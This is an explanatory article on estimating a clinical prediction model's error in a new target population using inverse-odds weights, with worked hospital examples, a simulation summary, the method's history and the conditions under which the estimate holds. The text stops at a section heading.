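# Estimating a prediction model's error in a new population with inverse-odds weights, and when the estimate fails

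## What is being estimated, and why does the source error mislead?

A prediction model uses facts about a case, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, to predict an outcome, such as how long the patient will stay in hospital. Its developers usually test it on cases whose outcomes they already know and average its errors. This average, the test error, describes the population those cases came from. When people use the model in another population, such as a second hospital with a different kind of patient, its average error may be larger or smaller, and often nobody has the outcomes needed to measure it.

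We can sometimes estimate the error in the new population from the errors in the old one and a description of who is in the new one. Epidemiologists call this a problem of transportability, while computer scientists treat it as covariate shift or domain adaptation. The simplest solution gives each case from the old population an inverse-odds weight, which is larger for kinds of case that are more common in the new population than in the old one, and then takes the weighted average of the errors.

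### The model, the loss and the target error

Y is the outcome, and X is the covariates, the information recorded about a case before its outcome. The model is a function g that makes the prediction g(X). The *source sample* comes from the source population and has both X and Y for every case. The *target sample* comes from the target population, where someone wants to use the model, and has only X. The indicator S is 1 for source cases and 0 for target cases.

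A loss measures the error of one prediction. If the model predicts a stay of 6 days and the patient stays 9, the squared loss is (9 − 6)² = 9 and the absolute loss is 3. The average squared loss over many cases is the mean squared error, or MSE. When the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 or 0, and the model predicts a probability, the MSE is called the Brier score. If the model gives a patient a 0.8 chance of dying and the patient lives, the squared loss is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

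The quantity to estimate is the average loss in the target population:

target error = E[L(Y, g(X)) | S = 0]

L is the loss, and E[ … | S = 0] is an average over the target population. Replacing S = 0 with S = 1 gives the source error, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The model g stays fixed throughout. Fitting a better model for the target population is a separate task, and Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, distinguish it from assessing g. When they assess g, they do not assume that it has the right form. A bad model also has a target error, and a prospective user would want to know it.

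However, the evaluation cases must have played no part in fitting g. Fitting chooses the model's parameters to make the errors small on the training cases, partly by adapting to noise, so the errors on those cases are too small. Weighting them for a different population does not correct this. Steingrimsson and colleagues split their data at random into a training set and a test set. If the model was already fitted on other data, every available case can go into the test set. Choosing the best of several models by their errors on a set of cases also makes the chosen model's error on those cases look too small. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, therefore chose the best model for each hospital in an inner loop of data splitting and estimated its error in an outer loop, on cases that had no influence on the choice.

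X may include covariates that the model g doesn't use, because the model's error can still depend on them. For example, a model that predicts hospital stays from diagnosis alone can make bigger mistakes for older patients.

### Why the target has no outcomes

A model's error in a target population can be computed directly if outcomes are known for a decent sample of that population. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, lacked such outcomes. They wanted to know how well a model of lung cancer diagnosis within six years would perform among all Americans eligible for screening. Their outcomes came from 25,825 participants in the CT arm of the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled people from 2002 to 2004 and followed them until the end of 2009. To describe the target population, they used NHANES,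 a health survey representative of the US population outside institutions, in which 189 usable respondents met the trial's entry criteria. NHANES observes people at one point in time, so it has no later diagnoses. The trial did not represent eligible people nationally either, because its participants had more education and were less ethnically and racially diverse.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) lists expert adjudication and costly measurement, along with long follow-up, as reasons why true outcomes often exist only for small, selected samples. In lending and medicine, an outcome may be known only after someone has made a decision. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the examples of borrowers whose loan was approved and patients who received a diagnostic test. Outcomes can therefore be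 missing from the source sample too, and the paper adds a second correction for this. The basic method assumes that every source case has its outcome.

Source data also tend to be chosen for convenience. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing medical models on new data, a validation study should represent the population in which doctors will use the model. Most such studies instead use data that were left over from earlier research or were easy to collect locally.

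### How the same model gets two different errors

Suppose a model predicts days in hospital. Its developers test it on 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are younger and 200 older. A second hospital is thinking of adopting the model and has drawn a sample of 1,000 of its own new admissions, 400 younger and 600 older. It has their ages on file, but their stays are not over. (This hospital could just wait a few weeks. Morrison and colleagues would have had to wait six years.)

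| Age group | Source test sample | Target sample | Model's MSE in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 400 | 4 |
| Older | 200 | 600 | 16 |

An MSE of 4 corresponds to a typical miss of 2 days, and an MSE of 16 to a typical miss of 4. The developers' test error mixes the two groups in the proportions of their own sample:

source MSE = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4

If the model makes the same errors at each age in the second hospital, the mix there gives

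target MSE = 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.2

The typical error rises from about 2.5 days to about 3.3. A hospital that rejects any model with an MSE above 8 would accept this one based on its published test error, and so break its own rule. The published figure of 6.4 is correct for the developers' patients, but the second hospital has different patients.

This is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the two populations differ in their covariates, here age, but the distribution of the outcome among patients with the same covariates is the same in both. The second condition justifies using the 4 and the 16 at the new hospital, but a target sample without outcomes cannot confirm it. For example, older patients might stay longer at the new hospital because the town has too few care homes to discharge them to. In that case the relationship between age and outcome has changed as well as the mix of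 ages, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) treats these as separate causes of a change in performance.

The two causes add up neatly. Write m₁(X) for the model's expected loss given the covariates in the source, and m₀(X) for the same thing in the target. A formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) then reads, in this notation:

target error − source error = { E[m₁(X) | S = 0] − E[m₁(X) | S = 1] } + E[m₀(X) − m₁(X) | S = 0]

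The part in braces keeps the source's losses and changes only the mix of cases. In the example it is 11.2 − 6.4 = 4.8. The last part is zero if the model has the same MSE at each age in both hospitals. If the older patients' MSE at the second hospital were 20, that part would be 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the true target MSE would be 13.6. Reweighting the source errors can recover the 4.8 but not the 2.4.

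### Prediction error modifiers

Age makes the source error misleading in this example because the model's error varies with it. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a covariate a *prediction error modifier*, meaning that for a given model and loss, the expected loss among source cases changes with the covariate's value. The source sample includes outcomes, so anyone can check this by comparing the average loss in its different age groups.

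A covariate can predict the outcome strongly and still not modify the error. If older patients stay much longer, but the model accounts for this and its errors are about as large for them as for younger patients, then age predicts the outcome well without modifying the error. The reverse also happens, as with the model above that does not use age. Because the definition refers to a particular model, a covariate that modifies one model's error may not modify another's.

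For two groups, the part of the gap that comes from the mix is a product:

gap = (older share in target − older share in source) × (MSE for older − MSE for younger) = (0.6 − 0.2) × (16 − 4) = 4.8

The gap disappears if either factor is zero. If the MSE were 8 in both age groups, the source and target MSEs would both be 8, whatever the ages of the second hospital's patients. If instead the second hospital also had 80% younger patients, its MSE would be 6.4, the same as the source's, despite the large difference in error between the age groups. A gap of this kind therefore requires a modifier whose distribution differs between the two populations. With three or more groups, such a modifier does not always produce a gap. If the MSEs were 4, 10 and 16, and the target had fewer middle-aged patients and correspondingly more young and old patients, in equal numbers, the changes would cancel.

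Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with artificial data on a single covariate. Cases with larger values are more likely to come from the target and are harder to predict. The MSE is 0.47 in the source and 0.74 in the target, so a user who relied on the source figure would underestimate the model's error in the target.

A better model sometimes helps, but even a model of exactly the right form can have an error modifier, because some outcomes are noisier than others. In a simulation in the same work, the noise grows with the covariate, and cases with high values again tend to come from the target. A correctly specified model, fitted to the training data in the usual way, had an average MSE of 22.5 on the source test data, less than half its true MSE of 45.8 in the target.

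The target error can also be lower than the source error. If 90% of the second hospital's patients had been in the younger group, the target MSE would have been 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2, and the developers' 6.4 would have overstated the model's error there. Tuwani and Beam trained models at one American hospital and tested them at another, for many pairs of hospitals. Performance fell in 87% of the transfers when the task was to predict death, but in only 58% when the task was to predict the remaining days in intensive care. These hospitals differed in more than their mix of patients, so not every change was covariate shift. Still, expecting a model to do somewhat worse elsewhere would have been a poor guide to the second task.

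### Separate samples or one cohort

So far the two samples have come from two different places. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial to a target population* (Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the source is part of the target. The paper is about applying trial results to other patients, but the distinction applies equally to model error, and it changes the quantity to be estimated.

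In a *separate* design (called "non-nested" in the literature), investigators sample the source and the target independently. The target error is E[L(Y, g(X)) | S = 0], the average loss over the target alone. In a *nested* design, the source cases are a selected part of a broader cohort that represents the target population. Investigators have covariates for everyone in the cohort but outcomes only for the source cases. The target error is E[L(Y, g(X))], the average loss over the whole cohort, including the source cases.

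*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* gives a similar example, in which developers build a heart disease model from adults in Manchester's hospitals. Evaluating the model across all UK hospitals, including Manchester's, resembles the nested case. People who visit their family doctor belong to a different population, so evaluating the model among them resembles the separate case.

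The same records can sometimes be used to estimate a model's error in a whole eligible population or in only one part of it. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study identified 2,099 patients eligible for a trial of heart surgery, of whom 780 entered the trial and 1,319 declined, and it followed both groups. Estimating the model's error among all eligible patients, using outcomes from only some of them, would be a nested design. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) instead used surgical patients who had declined the trial as the source and estimated the Brier score among the trial's surgical patients alone.

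Suppose the 2,000 hospital patients in the table were a single cohort, and only the first 1,000 had outcomes. The cohort has 1,200 younger and 800 older patients, so if the MSE in each age group is unchanged, the target MSE for the whole cohort is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8, compared with 11.2 before.

That 8.8 is meaningful only because the whole cohort represents a population of interest. With separate samples, the pooled average depends on how many records each side supplied. If the second hospital had sent 4,000 patients with the same 40:60 mix, the pooled figure would rise from 8.8 to 10.24, though neither population had changed. Dahabreh and colleagues trace this to the sampling fraction, the share of the target population that ends up in the data, which investigators know in a nested design but usually not in a separate one. Without it, they cannot work out how large the source is relative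 to the target, so they cannot estimate an average over the two combined. They can still estimate the average over the target alone, which for the second hospital is 11.2 whether it sends 1,000 records or 4,000.

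## How do inverse-odds weights turn source errors into a target estimate?

With one covariate and two age groups, we calculated the second hospital's error by finding each group's MSE in the source sample and averaging the two in the target's proportions. This rarely works with real data because there are too many kinds of patient. Twenty yes/no covariates define more than a million, so a test sample of 1,000 leaves nearly all of them empty. With a continuous covariate such as blood pressure, perhaps no two patients match exactly. Weighting reaches the same average without grouping patients. It keeps each source case's loss the same and changes only how much that case counts in the average.

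### The ideal weight

Let f(x | S = 0) be the density of the covariates in the target population, which measures how common the covariate pattern x is there, and let f(x | S = 1) be the density in the source. As before, m₁(x) is the model's expected loss for source cases with pattern x. Suppose that the expected loss for each pattern is the same in the target, an assumption that the next section examines. Then the target error is m₁(x) averaged over the target's covariates. Multiplying and dividing by the source density turns this into an average over the source:

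target error = ∫ m₁(x) f(x | S = 0) dx = ∫ m₁(x) × [ f(x | S = 0) / f(x | S = 1) ] × f(x | S = 1) dx

The ratio in square brackets is the ideal weight. It is above 1 for patterns that are more common in the target than in the source and below 1 for patterns that are less common in the target. Machine-learning papers often call this ratio the importance and the method importance weighting.

In the hospital example, younger patients make up 40% of the target and 80% of the source, so their weight is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Older patients get 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The weighted average of the source losses is

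0.8 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 × 16 = 1.6 + 9.6 = 11.2

which is the target MSE from the earlier calculation. Each younger patient in the developers' test set now counts as half a patient, and each older one as three.

### From two densities to one classifier

The ideal weight requires two densities, and densities are hard to estimate. Morrison and colleagues point out that the task becomes difficult with even a moderate number of covariates, while many established methods can estimate a probability given a long list of them. Bayes' rule makes it possible to swap the first task for the second. Pool the two populations and write f(x) for the density of the covariates in the pool. Then

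f(x | S = 0) = Pr[S = 0 | x] f(x) / Pr[S = 0]

f(x | S = 1) = Pr[S = 1 | x] f(x) / Pr[S = 1]

Dividing the first line by the second cancels f(x), the part that was hard to estimate:

f(x | S = 0) / f(x | S = 1) = ( Pr[S = 0 | x] / Pr[S = 1 | x] ) × ( Pr[S = 1] / Pr[S = 0] )

The odds that a case belongs to the source are Pr[S = 1 | x] / Pr[S = 0 | x], so the first factor on the right is the inverse of those odds. The second factor doesn't involve x, so it is the same for every case and doesn't change how much one case counts relative to another. The ideal weight is therefore the inverse-odds weight times a constant.

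The remaining quantity to estimate is the probability that a record comes from the source sample, given its covariates. This is an ordinary binary classification problem. In the pooled hospital data, 800 of the 1,200 younger patients come from the source, so the probability is 2/3 and the inverse odds are (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. Among the older patients, 200 of 800 come from the source, so the probability is 1/4 and the inverse odds are 3.

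A classifier can tell source from target only if their covariates differ, so a good classifier is, in a sense, a bad sign. If the two hospitals had the same mix of patients, the best classifier would give every patient the same probability of coming from the target hospital, equal to the target's share of the combined sample. Every patient would then get the same weight, and the weighted estimate would equal the ordinary test error.

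### Why the sampling fractions do not matter

When the source and target samples are drawn separately, the sampling fractions are usually unknown. This seems like a serious problem because the method relies on the probability of belonging to the source.

Steingrimsson and colleagues show that it is harmless. Let a be the share of the source population that enters the data and b the share of the target population. If neither share depends on the covariates, then

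inverse odds in the data = inverse odds in the populations × (b / a)

Suppose the developers' hospital has 50,000 patients, 40,000 younger and 10,000 older, and the second hospital has 4,000 younger and 6,000 older. The inverse odds in the full populations are 4,000 / 40,000 = 0.1 for younger patients and 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6 for older ones. The samples of 1,000 contain 2% of the first population and 10% of the second, so b / a is 5, and the inverse odds in the data are 0.5 and 3. Both are five times too large, but older patients still count six times as much as younger ones, so an analyst can get the right answer without knowing the size of either population.

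Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as an intercept plus a term for each covariate, so multiplying the odds by a constant changes only the intercept.

The argument fails if one of the samples favours certain kinds of people within its own population. If the second hospital sent mostly weekday admissions, b would differ between planned and emergency patients instead of being constant. NHANES deliberately oversamples some groups, so Morrison and colleagues adapted their estimators to count each respondent according to the survey's own weights, which also adjust for people who did not respond.

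### The estimator, step by step

The whole procedure takes five steps:

1. Put the covariates of the source test cases and of the target cases into one file, and label each row S = 1 or S = 0.
2. Fit a model that predicts S from the covariates, such as a logistic regression, and obtain for each source case the estimated probability p̂(X) of belonging to the source.
3. Compute each source case's weight, ŵ(X) = (1 − p̂(X)) / p̂(X).
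4. Multiply each source case's loss by its weight.
5. Add up the products and divide by the number of target cases, n₀, or by the sum of the weights.

As a formula, with the first choice of denominator:

estimated target error = (1 / n₀) × Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) L(Yᵢ, g(Xᵢ)), summed over the source test cases

The target cases contribute no losses, because they have no outcomes. They affect the estimate only through the weights (and through n₀).

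The first step requires both samples to record their covariates in the same way. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, carried the results of a breast cancer trial over to 46,739 patients in a national registry. The status of the tumour marker HER2 was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients but only 10% of the registry's, because testing was less common when the trial began. They merged "unknown" with "negative" in both samples. Without a fix like this, the membership model would have treated a difference in how often patients were tested as a difference between the patients themselves.

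The second step can use any classifier that produces probabilities. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes one team that fitted penalised logistic regressions, which shrink their coefficients to avoid overfitting, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Steingrimsson and colleagues propose fitting the membership model on the test data when evaluating g, and fitting a separate one on the training data if weights are also used to build g. This keeps the evaluation independent of the training.

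In the hospital example the last step gives

(800 × 0.5 × 4 + 200 × 3 × 16) / 1,000 = 11,200 / 1,000 = 11.2

Now suppose the second hospital had sent only 500 records, 200 younger and 300 older. The inverse odds become 200 / 800 = 0.25 and 300 / 200 = 1.5, half of what they were. The estimate is

(800 × 0.25 × 4 + 200 × 1.5 × 16) / 500 = 5,600 / 500 = 11.2

The weights have halved, and so has the denominator.

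Dividing by the number of target cases works because the source cases' weights add up to about that number. In each age group, the weight is the target count divided by the source count, so multiplying it by the source count gives the target count: 800 × 0.25 = 200 and 200 × 1.5 = 300. Dividing by the number of source cases would be right for the ideal weights, which average 1 over the source, but with inverse-odds weights from this smaller file it would wrongly give 5,600 / 1,000 = 5.6. The mistake is hard to notice because 5.6 is a plausible MSE for this model.

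The two denominators agree in this example, but with a fitted regression they usually differ a little. If every estimated weight were 10% too large, dividing by n₀ would give 12.3, while dividing by the sum of the weights would still give 11.2, because the excess cancels. Dividing by the sum also keeps the estimate between the smallest and largest observed loss, whereas dividing by n₀ can give an estimate outside that range, such as a misclassification rate above 100%. Steingrimsson and colleagues and Morrison and colleagues both divide by n₀. *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021), which concerns treatment effects, gives both formulas.

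The weights are estimates, so a confidence interval should account for their uncertainty. One way is to bootstrap, which means drawing new samples with replacement from the source and target cases, repeating all five steps on each draw, including fitting the membership model, and measuring how much the results vary.

### When the source is part of the target

In a nested design the target includes the source cases, so each of them must stand for itself as well as for the cases like it that lack outcomes. The weight becomes the inverse of the probability of belonging to the source, 1 / p̂(X), and the denominator becomes the size of the whole cohort. The two kinds of weight differ by exactly 1:

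1 / p = 1 + (1 − p) / p

The 1 is the case itself, and the rest is the inverse-odds weight, which represents the others.

Take again the single cohort of 2,000 patients, in which 800 of the 1,200 younger patients and 200 of the 800 older ones have outcomes. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/4, so the weights are 1.5 and 4 instead of 0.5 and 3. The estimate is

(800 × 1.5 × 4 + 200 × 4 × 16) / 2,000 = 17,600 / 2,000 = 8.8

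This matches the whole-cohort figure calculated directly from the age groups. Inverse-odds weights on the same data would have given 11.2, the model's error among the 1,000 patients without outcomes.

Some analysts instead compute the nested weights by stacking the source cases on top of the full cohort, so that every source case appears twice, and taking inverse odds in the stacked file. For younger patients this gives 1,200 / 800 = 1.5, as before. Webster-Clark, Filion and Platt (2024), in *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, warn that in nested studies these weights can perform worse than inverse-probability weights fitted with a weighted regression.

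*Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* evaluates models meant to help hospital doctors choose antibiotics, and is a real example of the nested case. The models would be used on every admission in a certain group, but some of those admissions lacked the label needed to score a prediction. The researchers fitted a random forest to estimate each admission's probability of having a label, then weighted each labelled admission by the inverse of that probability.

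### A simulation with a known answer

We can check the weighted estimate in a simulation, where we can calculate the true target error, but not with real target data that lack outcomes. Steingrimsson and colleagues ran the simulation mentioned earlier 10,000 times, with 1,000 cases in each run.

Each case has one covariate X, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an outcome

Y = 1 + X + 0.5X² + noise

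The noise grows with X. The log odds of belonging to the source are 1.5 − 0.3X, so about 82% of cases near X = 0 are in the source, compared with half near X = 5 and about 18% near X = 10. The true inverse-odds weight therefore rises from 0.22 at X = 0 to 1 at X = 5 and about 4.5 at X = 10. Half the data were used to fit the prediction models and the other half to evaluate them.

One prediction model had the correct form, with terms for X and X², and the other was a straight line in X, which cannot follow the curve. The researchers fitted each model twice, once without weights and once with inverse-odds weights on the training cases. In every setting they then estimated the target MSE with weights from a logistic regression of the correct form.

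| Prediction model | Fitted with weights? | True target MSE | Average source MSE | Average weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form | No | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Right form | Yes | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line | No | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line | Yes | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

In all four rows, the weighted estimate is on average within 0.1 of the true target error, while the ordinary test error is 14 to 32 points too low. This holds whether or not the prediction model is correct.

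The rows also show that weighting the training cases changes the model, while weighting the test losses changes only the estimate of its error. Weighted training cut the straight line's true target MSE from 66.3 to 58.0 but raised its source MSE from 34.5 to 43.6. A line cannot fit the curve everywhere, and the weights made it fit better at the high values of X, where target cases are common. The model of the right form had no such misfit to correct, and weighting made it slightly worse (46.2 against 45.8) because the fit then depended mostly on fewer cases.

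The paper writes the noise as N(0, X), which by the usual convention makes X the variance, but the results in its table fit only if X is the standard deviation. In that case, the noise alone contributes the average of X² to the MSE, about 44.6 in the target and 22.0 in the source, and the best model's MSEs of 45.8 and 22.5 are just above these minimums. If X were the variance, the noise would contribute only about 6.1 and 3.9, and a model of the right form could not have an MSE near 45.8.

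However, the simulation's conditions are favorable: it has a single covariate, no weight far above 4.5, and a membership model known to have the correct form. The averages over 10,000 runs also measure only the estimator's bias. In a single run, with about 250 source cases in the test half, the estimate can be off by much more than 0.1.

### Choosing between models

Weighting the errors can also change which model looks best. Suppose a rival to the hospital model has an MSE of 7 for younger patients and 9 for older ones. On the source sample its MSE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4, worse than the first model's 6.4. At the second hospital it would be 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.2, much better than the first model's 11.2. Developers often choose between models by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, fit the model on all parts but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat until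 each part has been left out once. Ordinary cross-validation on source data would favour the wrong model for the second hospital. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proposes multiplying each left-out error by its weight. The paper proves that when the parts are single cases and the density ratio is known, the weighted score equals, on average, the target error of a model trained on one case fewer, for any loss and any kind of model. In a toy regression, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training cases. The mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted kind, against 0.069 for the best possible choice. The gains on real data were smaller.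 Across 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, in which a classifier predicted the movement a person intended, weighted cross-validation beat the ordinary kind on three and tied on eleven. The paper also warns that a score that is right on average can still lead to a bad choice, because it varies from sample to sample.

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* argues that using a model flexible enough to follow the true relationship everywhere doesn't remove the need for weights. A model that is too flexible has a huge variance, so someone still has to choose the right amount of flexibility, normally by cross-validation. Under covariate shift, cross-validation is biased unless the errors are weighted.

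### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians had the basic idea first. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson gave each sampled unit a weight inversely proportional to its probability of being in the sample. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, this showed that an estimate can be unbiased even when the probabilities are unequal, provided that they are known and none is zero. Survey designers know these probabilities because they set them, but the probability that a given patient ends up in a model developer's test data is unknown. Transporting a model's error therefore requires an extra step, estimating that probability with a membership model. Surveys that use opt-in online panels have the same problem, and one standard response is also to estimate the missing probabilities.

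*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the weights to prediction under covariate shift and made the link to sample surveys explicit. The paper is about fitting a model rather than evaluating one. It proves that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight when the model has the wrong form, and that equal weights are best when it has the right form. The simulation above shows the same pattern. In samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two.

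*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) distinguishes the effect of selection on training from its effect on evaluation. Some learning methods, such as logistic regression, model the outcome given the covariates directly, and with enough data they reach the same answer from a selected sample as from a random one. An error estimate, however, averages over the covariates, so selection always affects it. Zadrozny concluded that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. The paper also proposes estimating the selection probabilities with an ordinary classifier, using selection as the label.

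Zadrozny demonstrated the weighting on records of people who had given money to a charity, using the size of each gift as the loss. The average gift was 15.62. Zadrozny then selected people at random, with a probability of 0.3 for those in the lower four income levels and 0.9 for those in the upper four. People with higher incomes tend to give more, so the plain average was consistently too high across 1,000 such selections. Each person's weight was the overall selection probability divided by their own, which gave 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for the lower group and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for the upper. The weighted estimates centred on 15.62, with slightly more spread. The selection probabilities were known, so the demonstration did not test the classifier step.

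Epidemiologists arrived at the same weights while trying to apply the results of randomised trials to patients outside them. The review by Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues dates the field's first attempts to adapt weighting for this purpose to the end of the 2000s. Westreich and colleagues (2017), in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*, derived the inverse-odds form and illustrated it with a small numerical example. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, now lists it among the usual approaches. For a trial, the weights also need a component for the treatment each patient received. Estimating a fixed prediction model's error involves no treatment comparison, so the inverse odds are enough.

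In the same year, *Evaluating disease prediction models using a cohort whose covariate distribution differs* (2017) used weights to estimate the performance of a model that predicted ovarian cancer. The model was meant for American women in general, but the cohort available for testing it consisted of California teachers. Steingrimsson and colleagues set out the theory for any loss function in 2021, covering separate and nested designs and models of the wrong form. In 2022, Morrison and colleagues added estimators that also model the loss. Two extensions cover measures that a simple average of losses cannot handle. In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues estimate how well a model ranks cases. This measure compares pairs of cases, one with the outcome and one without, so each pair needs a weight. Steingrimsson (2022), in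 *Extending prediction models for use in a new target population*, covers outcomes that are times until an event, such as death or relapse.

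## Under what conditions does the weighted error equal the target error?

The weights gave the right answer in the hospital example because we assumed that, at any given age, the model makes the same errors in both hospitals. With real data, an analyst has to justify that assumption. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the weighted source error equals the target error under two conditions, conditional independence and positivity.

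### The two conditions

*Conditional independence* means that, for every covariate pattern x that occurs in the target population,

f(Y | X = x, S = 1) = f(Y | X = x, S = 0)

Each side is the distribution of the outcome among cases with pattern x. If age group is the only covariate, older patients, for example, must have the same distribution of lengths of stay in both hospitals. Once we know a patient's age group, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the length of stay.

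*Positivity* means that, for every such x,

Pr[S = 1 | X = x] > 0

Every kind of case in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source. If the second hospital has a maternity ward and the developers' hospital doesn't, the source has no losses for maternity patients, and reweighting the other patients can't supply them.

Both conditions apply only to patterns that occur in the target. If the developers' hospital also treats children and the second hospital doesn't, the children get a weight of zero and don't bias the estimate. For separate samples, *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* requires the probability of belonging to the source to stay away from both 0 and 1. The proof below doesn't need this stricter rule.

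In a nested design the target is the whole cohort, so the conditions must hold for every covariate pattern in the cohort. Positivity keeps its form, and conditional independence becomes f(Y | X = x, S = 1) = f(Y | X = x). A violation of conditional independence biases the estimate less than it does with separate samples, because some of the target cases have outcomes. In the single cohort of 2,000 patients, if the older patients without outcomes have an MSE of 20 instead of 16, the true error is 10.0 and the weighted estimate is 8.8, which is too low by 1.2. With separate samples, the same violation made the estimate too low by 2.4.

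Conditional independence concerns the whole distribution of the outcome. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) assumes it instead of the weaker condition that only the averages agree, because its method is meant to transport quantities other than the average outcome, such as the MSE (see the next section). For a yes/no outcome the two conditions are the same, since one probability determines the whole distribution.

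### The proof, line by line

Write L for the loss L(Y, g(X)), and m₁(X), as before, for the expected loss among source cases with covariates X.

1. target error = E[ L | S = 0 ]. This is the definition.
2. = E[ E[ L | X, S = 0 ] | S = 0 ]. Average the losses within each covariate pattern, then average the results in the target's proportions. This step is always valid.
3. = E[ ∫ L(y, g(X)) f(y | X, S = 0) dy | S = 0 ]. Write out the inner average, in which each possible loss counts as often as its outcome occurs in the target.
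4. = E[ ∫ L(y, g(X)) f(y | X, S = 1) dy | S = 0 ]. Swap the target's outcome distribution for the source's. **This line uses conditional independence.** It also uses positivity, because the source must have an outcome distribution for every pattern in the target.
5. = E[ m₁(X) | S = 0 ]. The inner average is now the expected source loss.

Investigators can estimate everything in line 5. They can estimate m₁(X) from the source sample and average it over the covariates in the target sample. Two more lines turn line 5 into a weighted average of source losses. Let p(X) be Pr[S = 1 | X], and let I(S = 1) be 1 for source cases and 0 for the rest.

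6. m₁(X) = E[ I(S = 1) L / p(X) | X ]. **This line uses positivity**, because p(X) must not be zero. Among the 800 older patients in the pooled hospital file, only the 200 from the source have losses, and these average 16. Counting the other 600 as zero gives an average of 4, and dividing by p = 1/4 restores the 16.
7. target error = E[ I(S = 1) × ((1 − p(X)) / p(X)) × L ] / Pr[S = 0]. To average over the target, count each pattern in proportion to 1 − p(X), the share of its cases that come from the target. Multiplying line 6 by this share produces the inverse-odds weight. In the hospital example, the line gives 5.6 / 0.5 = 11.2.

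For a nested design, the averages in lines 2 to 5 are over the whole cohort instead of over S = 0. Averaging line 6 over the cohort then completes the proof, and the weight is 1 / p(X).

No line of the proof depends on how g makes its predictions. The true relationship between covariates and outcome must be the same in source and target, but it can be unknown. Ulichney and Coston likewise treat both the model and the loss as black boxes. Line 4 requires slightly less than conditional independence, since it holds even if the outcome's distribution given the covariates changes, as long as the expected loss given the covariates stays the same.

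### Which covariates the weights need

Morrison and colleagues base the weights on all the covariates in X, including those the model doesn't use. Steingrimsson and colleagues warn that conditional independence may require many more covariates than anyone would want in a prediction model.

The weighted error can differ from the target error when an unmeasured covariate affects the outcome and also differs between the populations. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) states the condition as the absence of such covariates. Only differences that remain among cases with the same measured covariates matter.

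Suppose that older patients who live alone stay longer and less predictably, because nobody at home can look after them. The model does not account for this. At the developers' hospital, 20% of older patients live alone, and the model's MSE is 32 for them and 12 for the other older patients, which averages to the 16 in the original table. At the second hospital, 60% of older patients live alone. The MSE for all older patients there is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 32 = 24, and the true target MSE is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 24 = 16. Weights based only on age still give an estimate of 11.2.

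Adding living arrangements to the membership model fixes this. The source has 160 older patients who live with someone and 40 who live alone, while the target has 240 and 360, so their weights are 1.5 and 9:

(800 × 0.5 × 4 + 160 × 1.5 × 12 + 40 × 9 × 32) / 1,000 = 16,000 / 1,000 = 16

The model is unchanged and still doesn't use living alone as a predictor. However, both hospitals must record whether patients live alone. If only the developers do, they can see that the model's error varies with it, but they can't compute the weights.

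If 20% of older patients lived alone at both hospitals, the age weights would have been enough. Including a covariate that isn't needed usually makes the estimate less precise. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* makes this point about treatment effects and also warns against including a variable that separates the two populations completely, such as the country. The care-home shortage mentioned earlier is such a variable if all of the second hospital's patients live in a town with too few care homes and none of the developers' patients do. Leaving the shortage out then violates conditional independence, and including it violates positivity. No choice of covariates solves this problem, so the developers would need source data from a town with a similar shortage.

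### How conditional independence fails

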